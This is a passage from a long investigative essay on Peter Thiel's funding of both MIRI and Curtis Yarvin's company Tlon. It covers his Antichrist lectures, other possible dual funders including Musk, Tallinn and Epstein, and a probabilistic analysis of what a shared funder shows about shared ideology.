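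The institute once fit Thiel's description, but it had turned to the dangers of AI by 2005, before his first dated gift. Bailey introduced the 2007 interview by describing the institute's chief goal as making sure that smarter-than-human machines would be friendly. In 2008 Yudkowsky published a chapter on AI in an academic book about global catastrophes, and by 2011 the staff were wary of spreading technical knowledge. Thiel partly remembered this at Oxford, where he said the institute had wanted "to be a little bit careful", but that greatly understates how much of its work was about danger.

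Thiel is right that MIRI changed, though he probably dates the change too early. In 2015 MIRI was still doing technical research on how to make advanced AI safe, and it did not call for an international halt until 2024. By 2015 Thiel could have noticed a change of mood, with less talk of building AI and more doubt about surviving it.

Thiel stopped giving years before the 2022 post and the call for a halt, so neither can have been the reason. He was still interested in AI. OpenAI named him among its backers when it announced its launch in December 2015, so within a year of his last dated gift to MIRI he was supporting people who planned to build the technology.

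Thiel had also shown more sympathy for people worried about AI a few months before his Oxford speech. In a 2022 interview for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, he placed himself in the "accelerationist camp" but said that science and technology felt "somewhat like a trap". His main example was nuclear weapons, and he asked whether AI might be another apocalyptic technology. He thought people had slowed progress partly because the alternatives really were frightening. At Oxford he treated much the same fear as a sign that Yudkowsky's group had gone wrong.

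In a LessWrong discussion titled *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a commenter complained that Thiel had misquoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom and made no argument about whether AI is dangerous. The second complaint is fair, because a gloomy mood at the institute could still be justified. Another commenter sided with Thiel and proposed that engineers keep building and deal with bad side effects as they appear. Yudkowsky objects that the first bad side effect of a superhuman AI might leave nobody alive to deal with it.

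### The Antichrist lectures

In the autumn of 2025 Thiel recast the disagreement in theological terms in four lectures in San Francisco. Each lasted about two hours, and the last was on October 6. The lectures sold out, and the audience had to keep the contents off the record. *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (Washington Post, 2025) is based on recordings of them.

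In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rises to power before the end of the world. In the first lecture, on September 15, Thiel said that in the seventeenth or eighteenth century the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove. Today, Thiel said, the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* treated it as ironic that Thiel had helped start Yudkowsky's career.

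In his second Antichrist lecture, Thiel called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel thinks such people help the Antichrist without knowing it. Nineteen years before the lectures, Thiel, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had all spoken at the first Singularity Summit.

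Thiel argues that a would-be tyrant needs a reason for people to give up their freedom, and that fear of Armageddon is a very good one. He cites a verse in 1 Thessalonians in which people talk of "peace and safety" just before destruction comes. Someone who talks constantly about nuclear war, climate change or AI can offer safety in exchange for a world government. Such a government would be the worst outcome for anyone who believes in exit, because nobody could leave it. In the third lecture Thiel complained that Americans already cannot escape global taxation.

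Apart from the theology, this is very close to the answer Thiel gave about Joy in 2007. His view of a worldwide ban has barely changed, but Yudkowsky has gone from trying to build a safe AI to asking governments to stop anyone from building a superhuman one.

Critics have offered less flattering explanations. In The Skeptic's *Why billionaire Peter Thiel is suddenly talking about the antichrist*, Aaron Rabinowitz argues that the lectures repeat an old fear on the American right, that powerful people will destroy freedom while trying to improve the world. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir and has many investments in AI. He also thinks the theory prevents debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith with a servant of the Antichrist. The theory is convenient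 for Thiel, but his business interests can't be the whole explanation, because he already held the underlying view in 2007, when no government was about to restrict AI.

Thiel continued the campaign in 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) described his targets as climate activism and AI skepticism that come with demands for sweeping regulation and stronger global institutions. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports that he lectured in Rome from March 16 to 18, and that the conservative religious magazine First Things published his essay "The Pope and the Antichrist", written with Sam Wolfe, on July 15. The essay portrays the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about ethics and global coordination. Lichtenberg adds that Thiel has reportedly applied the argument to Pope Leo XIV because the pope is open to regulating AI.

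### Yudkowsky's case for a treaty

In an Atlantic article quoted by Gizmodo, Yudkowsky asked for "a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty", binding all the companies at once. That would avoid the problem Thiel saw in Joy's plan, in which careful people stop and reckless ones carry on. Yudkowsky also wrote that current technology doesn't give anyone enough control over how a smart AI turns out. If he is right, it hardly matters whether a free country or the Chinese military builds one first.

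"Luddite" is a poor description of Yudkowsky's position because the treaty would not stop all science. People could support it and still want faster progress in medicine, energy and spaceflight, the fields that Thiel thinks have stagnated.

Thiel's worry about enforcement is more serious. A ban would do little if one country could ignore it, so somebody would have to inspect data centers worldwide and pressure governments that refused. Most countries already accept inspections of their nuclear material without having merged into a world state, which suggests that a treaty could be much narrower than Thiel fears. But North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built a bomb, and a single exception might be enough to make a ban on superhuman AI fail completely. The choice between the two men's positions depends largely on whether an oppressive world government or a superhuman AI that nobody controls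 would be harder to recover from.

Thiel argued against rationalism on Conversations with Tyler in February 2024, but that August he conceded to the podcaster Joe Rogan that the effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that shares many of Yudkowsky's worries about AI, were winning the arguments.

### Ideology, profit or a taste for the unusual

A shared reactionary ideology explains Thiel's political spending better than his gifts to the institute. It fits the low opinion of voting in his Cato Unbound essay, his friendship with Yarvin and perhaps his money for Vance and Masters. But he funded the institute before neoreaction existed, and his last dated gift dates from about the same time as the earliest evidence that he knew Yarvin personally.

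The Antichrist lectures are also hard to reconcile with neoreaction. Thiel introduced himself as a "humble classical liberal", attacked Catholic thinkers who want to unite church and state, and worried that Vance was "too close to the Pope". Someone who wanted an all-powerful ruler would have less reason to fear a union of church and state. But as Reason's reporter noted, Thiel also complained of "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the Cold War CIA for acting on its own, so he is hardly a consistent liberal.

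The hope of profit is enough to explain Thiel's investment in Tlon, but not his gifts to the institute. Those gifts earned no return, and he told Bailey that he chose causes no company could profit from. The introduction to DeepMind proved valuable, but it came four years after his first dated gift, and he couldn't have foreseen it. If he had kept giving for such introductions, he would probably have lost interest when the institute sold the Summit at the end of 2012. Instead, he offered to match donations for two more winters.

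Influence is harder to dismiss as a motive. According to *Peter Thiel*, a wiki's copy of the Wikipedia article, Marc Andreessen thinks that Thiel has used provocative ideas to attract able people to his projects, rather than searching for them, since the days of his student newspaper. An unusual charity would serve that purpose well, especially one with many programmers among its supporters, and the Thiel Foundation did use the institute's name to advertise its fellowship. But this benefit wasn't necessarily why Thiel gave, and he could have got much of it from one or two donations.

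A taste for unpopular projects would explain the widest range of Thiel's payments, including those for anti-aging research, seasteading, the institute and possibly Urbit. He has professed this taste for almost twenty years, and in the July 2026 essay he wrote that the Antichrist interested him "mostly because nobody else is talking about it". But it doesn't explain how he chose among thousands of unpopular ideas, or why he didn't fund rural communes or campaigns to shrink the economy. Almost everything he chose promised faster technology or less government, so his libertarianism must have narrowed the choice.

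This taste may also explain why Thiel stopped, though he doesn't give that reason. In 2007 he wanted to fund work that nobody else would. By the end of January 2015, the month his last match closed, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller and Elon Musk had promised $10 million for AI safety research. Thiel could have decided that MIRI's cause no longer needed him, even if he still liked the people and agreed with them about the danger.

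## Whether any other investor funded both sides

Thiel counts as a funder of both because he gave to the Singularity Institute and his venture firm invested in Tlon. Critics often write that technology billionaires, in the plural, funded both movements. Seven other people are plausible candidates: the investors Marc Andreessen and Balaji Srinivasan, the MIRI donors Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and the financier Jeffrey Epstein.

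Any other investor has to meet the same two conditions as Thiel: a documented payment to an early AI-risk organization and another to a neoreactionary or his business. The second is harder to check because someone could own a small stake in Tlon without outsiders knowing.

### Marc Andreessen and Balaji Srinivasan

Andreessen co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invested alongside Thiel's Founders Fund in Tlon's seed round. In 2025, the firm bought Urbit addresses while Yarvin was leading the Urbit Foundation's strategy. Andreessen counts as a funder of neoreaction through his firm if Thiel does through Founders Fund.

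The New York Times' *Elon Musk consulted Curtis Yarvin, right-wing thinker, on third party* (2025) names Andreessen and Thiel among the technology leaders who have been Yarvin's friends. Andreessen has posted that people can read "Yarvin without becoming a monarchist". The post doesn't show how much of Yarvin's thinking he accepts.

There is no sign that Andreessen gave to an early AI-risk organization. Neither he nor his firm appears on MIRI's donor list. He could still have made a small or anonymous gift, but his later views make that unlikely. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress.

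His firm did invest in Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in 2024 to build a superhuman AI safely. That goal is close to the Singularity Institute's old one. But the firm bought equity in a new company run by a famous researcher, 24 years after the institute began, and the hope of profit is enough to explain the investment.

Srinivasan's tie to Tlon is weaker. He became a partner at Andreessen Horowitz in December 2013, and the firm may have invested in Tlon before he arrived. Nobody has published evidence that he invested his own money in the company. He had earlier co-founded Counsyl, a genetic testing company that Founders Fund also backed.

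Critics group Srinivasan with these investors mainly because of his ideas. In a speech in October 2013 he called for "an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology". He later wrote *The Network State*, a book about online communities that buy land and seek recognition as countries. Thiel and Friedman had promoted much the same idea of exit. Srinivasan has also invested in Pronomos, but that is weak evidence that he supports neoreaction, just as it is for Thiel.

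Balaji Srinivasan has no known gift to MIRI or any other early AI-risk organization, so he, like Andreessen, does not meet that condition. The Srinivasan among MIRI's donors, who gave $58,310, is Guy Srinivasan, a different person.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn's support for AI safety is larger than the total MIRI lists beside his name. That total is almost exactly the same as the Thiel Foundation's, but MIRI separately lists $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money. LittleSis, a volunteer-edited database of connections among powerful people, names Buterin and Craig Falls as the fund's other donors. If nearly all of the fund's grants to MIRI came from Tallinn, his total would be about $5 million. The fund also promised to match the first $1.6 million that MIRI raised in its late 2025 campaign. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), this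 was MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

Tallinn doesn't personally choose everything the fund supports. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities "in any way I see fit". Tallinn hoped the choices would help civilization survive and flourish, but he left them to Aaronson and the others he had invited. An unexpected recipient may reflect an adviser's preferences more than Tallinn's, but the payment would still count under the test, which depends only on who paid.

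Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, lists 466 grants from the fund, for work on subjects such as biosecurity and responsible AI. The recipients include the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that received $189,000 for general support in July 2023. It is also listed as the receiving charity in a 2025 entry, with Tallinn as the source of the money. The foundation says its purpose is to develop technology, talent and ideas for a freer and more abundant future. It tries to persuade Congress and federal agencies to adopt its policies, whereas Yarvin considered trying to influence an elected government a waste of time. No known neoreactionary runs the foundation.

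According to press reports, Tallinn gave just under $500,000 in 2022 to the foundation of Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple who campaign for higher birth rates through Pronatalist.org. This gift is harder to classify. Critics often place the campaign on the far right, partly because some of its supporters think, as many neoreactionaries do, that ability is largely inherited.

Malcolm Collins describes himself very differently in his Effective Altruism Forum profile, as "a long-time EA" (effective altruist). He says he is "trying to preserve the EA sociological profile in the face of demographic collapse". He means that the kind of people who join the movement have too few children, so there may be few of them in later generations. This assumes that parents pass on the relevant traits, whether through genes or upbringing.

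The Collinses' concern with birth rates doesn't commit them to Yarvin's view of government, and neoreaction is above all a theory about who should rule. Simone Collins ran for the Pennsylvania legislature in 2024, which a strict follower of Yarvin would be unlikely to do. Tallinn would count as having funded both sides if a belief in inherited differences were enough to make someone a neoreactionary, but that definition would also cover many people who have no objection to democracy.

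Tallinn's best-known investments, including the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, are in technology he also worries about. None of his known payments went to Yarvin or Tlon. The fund's list has hundreds of grants, so a small neoreactionary recipient could have been missed, but Tallinn's record is public enough that a large one probably would have been noticed.

### Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb

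Buterin is MIRI's largest named individual donor. LittleSis also lists gifts from him to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI; the Arc Institute, which does biomedical research; and the Methuselah Foundation, the anti-aging charity that Thiel also funded. None of these is neoreactionary, though the database is incomplete and probably misses smaller payments.

Buterin's ties to the neoreactionary side are social and commercial. LittleSis lists a connection with Srinivasan but no payment between them. Urbit has kept its register of addresses on Ethereum since 2019, so people who trade addresses pay fees to use the platform Buterin co-founded. Buterin doesn't fund Urbit through this arrangement.

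Buterin did receive money from Thiel. He won a $100,000 Thiel fellowship in 2014 and worked on Ethereum. He has now given MIRI more than three times as much as Thiel has. John Burnham, who had received the same grant three years earlier, went on to co-found Tlon, so the program had fellows on both sides of this comparison. The foundation could not have planned either result, since Ethereum had not launched when it chose Buterin and Tlon did not exist when it chose Burnham.

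McCaleb created Mt. Gox, an early Bitcoin exchange, and co-founded the payment networks Ripple and Stellar. MIRI credits him with donating $773,137, a little less than half of Thiel's total. Much of his other money has gone to the Astera Institute, which he founded and which funds scientific research, and to Vast, which builds space stations. Neither has a known connection with neoreaction. Fewer of his grants are public than Tallinn's, so it is less certain that he funded no neoreactionary venture, but no critic seems to have named such a payment.

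### Elon Musk

Musk meets the AI condition. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the year before. The institute used the money mainly for research grants, including $250,000 to MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. MIRI credits the Future of Life Institute with $412,252 in total. Some of Musk's money therefore reached MIRI, although his name isn't on the donor list.

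He also helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. Its founders talked about safety from the beginning, but they planned to build advanced AI as well as study its risks. The gift to the Future of Life Institute is better evidence because that money was specifically for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial.

Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Donald Trump and other Republicans. Vance was on the ticket, but the spending is weak evidence that Musk funded neoreaction, for the same reason that Thiel's money for Vance is. Musk had other motives, including public disagreements with the Biden administration over regulation, immigration and electric cars.

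Musk's work in government is better evidence of Yarvin's influence. In early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which tried to shrink the federal workforce and gain control over agencies' payments and data. The Nerd Reich's *'Yarvin is the brain' behind DOGE, Washington Post reports* (2025) quotes an unnamed person who had advised the department as saying "everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin". The adviser also said staff had put the theory into practice but couldn't admit it publicly.

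That is plausible, since Yarvin had proposed dismissing all government employees in 2012. But it is a large claim from an anonymous source, and many Republicans wanted a smaller civil service before Yarvin wrote about it. Yarvin also criticized DOGE for not taking enough power over the bureaucracy. In any case, taxpayers funded DOGE, and there is no report that it paid him.

The most direct contact came that July, after Musk had fallen out with Trump and said he was starting a third party. Two people briefed on the conversation told The New York Times that Musk had sought Yarvin's advice about the party. The paper found this surprising because Yarvin has no special knowledge of how to organize one. Its sources said Yarvin shared some of his political theories. Musk's representative didn't respond to the paper, and Yarvin declined an interview.

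The two men also disagreed on how people should vote. Yarvin has called for phone apps that would automate voting, to raise turnout and make the quality of candidates matter less, while Musk wanted hand-counted paper ballots. Yarvin opposes democracy, but his apps would turn voters into a disciplined bloc that follows a leader's instructions, which is closer to his usual views.

Steinhauser (2025), in *Elon Musk connects with indie Andrew Yang*, reported that Musk had also spoken to Yang, a former Democratic presidential candidate who had started his own party. Yang is not a neoreactionary, and his experience was much more relevant. Musk may not have done much with either adviser's suggestions. Kinnard (2025), in *Has Elon Musk really formed a new political party?*, wrote that it was unclear what steps, if any, he had taken to create the party.

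The New York Times mentions only a conversation between Musk and Yarvin, not a consulting fee that would have made Musk a patron of both sides. Some later writers have made more of the conversation. *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin* (Beauchamp, 2026) names Musk, Thiel and Vance as powerful people whom Yarvin has influenced, but for Musk it links to the same New York Times report, so it isn't separate evidence.

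Musk is not known to have invested in Tlon or paid any neoreactionary. Of the seven, he could most easily become a second investor to fund both sides. He has already funded AI safety and talks to Yarvin, so he would only have to invest in Yarvin's next company.

### Jeffrey Epstein and MIRI

Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for prostitution, and served about 13 months in custody. He died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex-trafficking charges. He gave money to many scientists and liked to be seen with them, which helped him look respectable after his conviction.

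Epstein's contact with MIRI was in October 2016, during its annual fundraiser. In *What MIRI does, and why*, an email released by the Justice Department, Yudkowsky (2016) explained the institute's research to him at length, from the mathematics of self-modifying AI to how to make a machine that doesn't resist being switched off. He added that MIRI expected to spend $1.6 million that year and had raised $257,000 toward a basic target of $750,000, with 12 days left.

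Epstein asked about the fundraiser, and Yudkowsky replied the next day that autumn might have been a worse time for it than MIRI had thought. He also worried that some donors had heard about a $500,000 grant, presumably because they might think MIRI no longer needed their money.

Other people at MIRI knew about the exchange. The first email opens with a note asking two colleagues, Rob and Nate, whether they objected to the text. In another message Yudkowsky assured Epstein that "Nate knows you're Jeffrey E," referring to Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director.

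MIRI's Rob Bensinger had given a much shorter account in 2019. He said Epstein had approached the institute in 2016 looking for organizations to fund, and that "we decided against pursuing the option". After the emails came out, a reader of the rationalist forums objected that this account left out a real discussion with a man who was already a convicted sex offender. The criticism is reasonable, because Bensinger's statement was accurate about the outcome but would have led most readers to imagine a quick refusal.

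Yudkowsky then gave his own account, which he said was from memory and might contain errors. He remembered from his notes that Epstein had asked for a call and hadn't understood the alignment problem very well. Colleagues told him that Epstein had then offered $300,000, that the offer made Epstein worth investigating, and that MIRI turned the money down. The sum would have been 40% of the fundraiser's target and more than the campaign had raised in its first month.

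He defended the order of events by arguing that a nonprofit can't investigate every potential donor before it knows whether the offer is serious. That is true of small donors, but Epstein's conviction was public, and someone at MIRI could have found it in a few minutes before the call. No available account or record indicates that MIRI accepted the $300,000.

### Epstein's earlier gifts

Yudkowsky said that earlier, in 2009, the Singularity Institute acted as fiscal sponsor for an open-source software project, letting the project receive tax-deductible donations through the institute. The project got $50,000 from Epstein. According to Yudkowsky, nobody at the institute noticed the name, and the staff didn't treat Epstein as a major donor because the gift wasn't for the institute itself.

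He didn't name the project, but it was probably OpenCog, an effort led by the researcher Ben Goertzel to build general AI. LittleSis lists both Epstein's foundation and the Singularity Institute as supporters of OpenCog. The database also connects the institute with another Epstein charity, the C.O.U.Q. Foundation, but gives no amount or date.

In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel describes the 2009 payments somewhat differently. He lists $2,000 that Epstein donated to the Singularity Institute for a videographer, $10,000 to sponsor a conference, and about $50,000 for Goertzel to spend six months writing a book, *Engineering General Intelligence*. The book sets out a design for the kind of system OpenCog was meant to become, so the last sum could be the $50,000 that Yudkowsky remembered.

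Goertzel reconstructed his figures mainly from the released emails and warns that some details may be slightly off. He mistakenly says that about $100,000 of Epstein's roughly $360,000 in support for his work came after the 2008 sentence. His own year-by-year list shows $100,000 in 2001 and $260,000 from 2009 onward. All the funding with a possible link to the Singularity Institute therefore came after Epstein's conviction.

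Epstein meets the AI condition only in the most literal sense. If Goertzel is right about the videographer, Epstein gave to the institute, but the gift was about one eight-hundredth of Thiel's total. The $50,000 was larger, about 8% of the institute's receipts for 2009, but it was meant for someone else's project.

### Whether Epstein funded neoreactionaries

The case for including Epstein rests mostly on his friendship with Thiel. Jacobin's *Jeffrey Epstein Encouraged Peter Thiel's Political Journey* (2026) cites hundreds of emails as evidence that he encouraged and helped Thiel's move into public politics. The Nation's *What Peter Thiel Saw in Jeffrey Epstein* (2026) counts more than 2,000 messages between them and argues that they shared many of the same obsessions.

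The Nation also reports that Epstein invested some $40 million in funds run by Valar Ventures, a firm that Thiel co-founded. This doesn't show that Epstein funded Thiel's political projects. Valar mostly backs financial technology companies and isn't among Tlon's known investors. It is also separate from Founders Fund, so investing in its funds didn't give Epstein a stake in Founders Fund's companies.

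Epstein's other contacts don't establish that another investor funded both sides. Fortune (2025) reported that documents released by members of Congress also mention Musk and Steve Bannon, who reportedly read Yarvin's blog. A meeting or planned visit doesn't establish funding, and Bannon is a political strategist, not one of neoreaction's writers.

Byline Times (2025) starts from a July 2016 email exchange between Epstein and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, and argues that ideas about racial hierarchy moved through institutions Epstein funded, longtermist organizations (which give great weight to the distant future) and AI networks. If so, Epstein may have helped spread a belief that many neoreactionaries hold. But that belief is far older than Yarvin's blog, and paying a scientist or institute that entertains it isn't the same as paying a neoreactionary. No known document records money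 from Epstein to Yarvin, Tlon or another neoreactionary writer.

### What remains unknown

Anyone else who funded both sides is most likely to be among the people who bought Urbit addresses. Tlon's 2016 buyers were mostly early users, and Urbit appealed to the same kind of programmer who read LessWrong, so at least one of them has probably given to MIRI. But they bought addresses to use or resell, and such small purchases wouldn't make them patrons in the sense critics mean.

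A larger patron could also have invested through Founders Fund or Andreessen Horowitz, which don't publish full lists of their investors. That patron might not know that some of the money had gone to Tlon. None of the candidates people name has a documented payment to both sides.

| Candidate | Payment to an early AI-risk organization | Payment to a neoreactionary or his business | Common patron? |
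|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and his firm | None known | Investment in Tlon and purchase of Urbit addresses | No |
| Balaji Srinivasan | None known | None known from his own money; tie through Andreessen Horowitz | No |
| Jaan Tallinn | Gifts to MIRI | None known; disputed gift to the Collinses' foundation | No |
| Vitalik Buterin | Gifts to MIRI | None known | No |
| Jed McCaleb | Gifts to MIRI | None known | No |
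| Elon Musk | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | None known; asked Yarvin for advice | No |
| Jeffrey Epstein | $2,000 to the Singularity Institute, by Goertzel's account; MIRI declined $300,000 | None known | No |

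## What a shared funder can and cannot prove about shared ideology

Thiel is the only investor known to have put money into both the Singularity Institute and a neoreactionary's business, so any argument that a shared funder shows a shared ideology depends on him. Several critics have made this argument, but they support its harder steps with friendships, leaked emails and the recipients' own writing rather than with the payments.

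### What the critics infer from the money

Elizabeth Sandifer, whose book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* discusses Yarvin and Yudkowsky together, draws the most direct connection. In *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, a 2022 Current Affairs interview with the magazine's editor, Nathan J. Robinson, she said that Thiel had "bankrolled Yarvin and bankrolled Yudkowsky", and concluded that "there's a network of people here who are increasingly powerful". She was talking about Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter at the time and had made his early money with Thiel. Her claim is fairly modest, because people in a network have to know and help one another but needn't believe the same things.

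Sandifer uses other evidence for shared beliefs. She points out that Yarvin found his first readers on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky was the main figure. In Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, she argues that the people who write about Yudkowsky overlap "somewhat heavily" with neoreaction. Her examples include Anissimov, whose blog More Right took its title from LessWrong, and Scott Alexander, who wrote both a sympathetic summary of neoreaction and a long refutation of it.

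Her book's title comes from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's community about a future AI that tortures everyone who failed to help create it. She considers it a reinvention of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, and she treats the panic it caused as a sign that the rationalists' faith in their own logic served them badly. Her criticism does not depend on Thiel's funding.

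In his 2014 Baffler article, *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich*, Corey Pein acknowledged that Thiel had never publicly endorsed neoreaction and claimed only that there was "a whiff of something Moldbuggy" in Thiel's writing. When Pein called Thiel and Yarvin "ideological comrades" in an article three years later, he relied on Yarvin's leaked emails, not on the investment in Tlon. Neither article mentions the Singularity Institute or MIRI, so they support a link between Thiel and Yarvin but not one between Yarvin and AI safety.

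The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a much broader argument in a 2024 paper about what they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (the first organized form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to settling and re-engineering space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's 2025 summary of the paper, lists their evidence: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and financial connections, and histories of eugenics and related movements.

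Gebru and Torres find that the seven ideologies share origins and members, expect either paradise or catastrophe, contain discriminatory attitudes, and have great influence in the technology industry. Money is relevant mainly to that influence. Jaiswal names Thiel, Tallinn, Buterin, Musk and Andreessen among the wealthy people who subscribe to these ideologies or to their vision of the future, and reports that such people have together contributed tens of billions of dollars. Gebru and Torres infer that this money has motivated much of the research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less anything a person can. They use the people and the texts as evidence that the ideologies belong together.

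Neoreaction is not one of the seven ideologies in the TESCREAL bundle. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of why companies want to build AGI. It traces that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, not to Yarvin. A critic who wants to use the paper against Thiel's two recipients has to add a link between them, probably the belief in inherited intelligence that Yarvin holds and that Gebru and Torres find among some rationalists.

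Third Bit's *Technofascism* instead connects the TESCREAL movements to Yarvin through hostility to democracy, and relies far more on funding as evidence. The essay describes Thiel's spending on Yarvin, on Vance and on the lawsuit against Gawker as "the consistent application of a single worldview", in which democratic institutions obstruct the people who ought to be in charge. It also says Thiel funded Yarvin's writing "through grants channeled via a nonprofit". This would be better evidence than the Tlon investment, because a grant for writing pays directly for the ideas. But the essay doesn't name the nonprofit, give the amount or date of any grant, or cite a tax filing, and more detailed accounts of Thiel's spending don't include such a grant. The essay also omits his gifts to MIRI, which fit a campaign against democracy much less well.

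Duncan wrote *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan thinks the public should know where such warnings come from. He describes a community that incubated "race science, and an affection for autocracy", along with a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy and "found the ear of several billionaire patrons". He doesn't allege a conspiracy, and writes that the people in his story are "not a secret society". He begins his case with the community's rituals, friendships and feuds, and its alumni in the AI labs and the charities that fund safety work.

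Together, these critics make a serious case. For about twenty years, Thiel has given money to people who think a few very clever people will decide the future, and that universities, the press and elected governments mostly get in their way. Some of the people he funded read the same blogs and went to the same events, and a few moved from one circle to the other. If he merely liked unusual ideas, he would have funded more people with different views.

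### How much a shared funder should change the odds

A gift is some evidence that the donor approves of the recipient, but the critics need to show that the two recipients agree with each other. Thiel could have liked the institute for its ambition and Yarvin for his view of history, even if the institute and Yarvin agreed about nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how much a shared funder should raise the estimated probability that two organizations share an ideology. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of small, unorthodox organizations share an ideology, so the probability for any one pair is 10% before considering funding. Suppose also that a funder supports both organizations in 30% of the pairs that share an ideology and in 10% of the pairs that don't. He then funds 30 of the 100 like-minded pairs and 90 of the other 900. Of the 120 pairs he funds, 30 share an ideology, so the probability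 rises to 25%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that the two recipients share an ideology start at 1 to 9. The funder's preference multiplies them by three, which gives 3 to 9, or a probability of one in four. The shared funding is real evidence, since it raises the probability from one in ten to one in four, but the recipients are still three times as likely not to share an ideology as to share one.

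The result depends on the ratio being three, and the ratio falls as the patron's interests widen. The patron has some chance, *b*, of funding both members of a pair for reasons unrelated to a common ideology, such as profit, curiosity or a friend's recommendation. A common ideology adds an extra chance, *a*, so the ratio is (*a* + *b*) / *b*, or 1 + *a*/*b*. In the example, *a* is 20 percentage points and *b* is 10. If the patron becomes richer and more curious and *b* rises to 40 points, the same 20 points from ideology give a ratio of only 1.5.

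| Funds both if they share an ideology | Funds both if they don't | Ratio | Probability that they share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row the patron funds everybody, and learning that he funded two particular groups tells us nothing.

Thiel doesn't fund everyone, but he has funded very different projects. Besides the eight nonprofits he presented in 2010, The New Yorker's *What Is It About Peter Thiel?* mentions a San Francisco restaurant and lounge called Frisson and *American Thunder*, a short-lived conservative magazine for NASCAR fans. The Baffler reported that his foundation has also paid for an institute to promote the ideas of René Girard, who taught him at Stanford. Thiel's funding is so varied that it is not strong evidence that two recipients, such as *American Thunder*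 and the Committee to Protect Journalists, share an ideology.

A long list of recipients also makes suggestive pairs easy to find. Twenty recipients form 190 pairs, and if one pair in ten would share an ideology regardless of the funder's intentions, that makes about 19 pairs. A critic looking for an alarming pair will usually find one. Yarvin's pairing with the Singularity Institute attracted attention largely because he later became notorious, while few people have asked what he has in common with the Santa Fe Institute.

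Critics can fairly answer that funding a restaurant reveals nothing about Thiel's politics, so it shouldn't dilute the evidence. Almost all the projects he chose for their ideas promised faster technology or less government. Two groups that share this loose outlook may well be three or more times as likely to both receive his money as two groups that don't. But the outlook was common around San Francisco before Thiel funded anything. If 60% of pairs of technology groups there already shared it, a ratio of three would raise the probability to 82%, and would show only that two such groups were both somewhat libertarian. An AI charity was much less likely to share Yarvin's wish to abolish elections, and if the starting probability was 1%, the same ratio would raise it to just under 3%.

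Shared recipients are an equally poor guide to what donors think. Morris writes in *Crying Through the Walls* that "the same billionaires", including Thiel and Tallinn, funded both the wider rationalist scene and Leverage Research, a private institute that did unorthodox psychology research. Both men also backed MIRI and DeepMind. Yet in late 2025, a few months after Thiel had likened the Antichrist to MIRI's founder, a fund that mostly distributes Tallinn's money was still offering to match donations to MIRI.

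Yarvin and Yudkowsky both published a great deal, so nobody has to guess their ideology from their funding. Their subjects hardly overlap. Thiel's payments would add to what their writing shows only if he knew of some agreement between them that they kept out of print, and nothing suggests that he did.

### Whether Thiel chose both for the same ideas

Two ideas are the likeliest candidates for something Thiel saw in both recipients: faith in exceptional intelligence and distrust of established institutions.

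Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) attributes both to Thiel himself. It argues that he, Musk and Andreessen believe they have superior judgment that lets them "pierce through conventional thought". Thiel's praise for the institute's "really smart people" in 2007 fits this well. Gebru and Torres find a preoccupation with IQ throughout the movements they study and trace it to early twentieth-century eugenicists. Yarvin thinks intelligence is largely inherited and differs between races.

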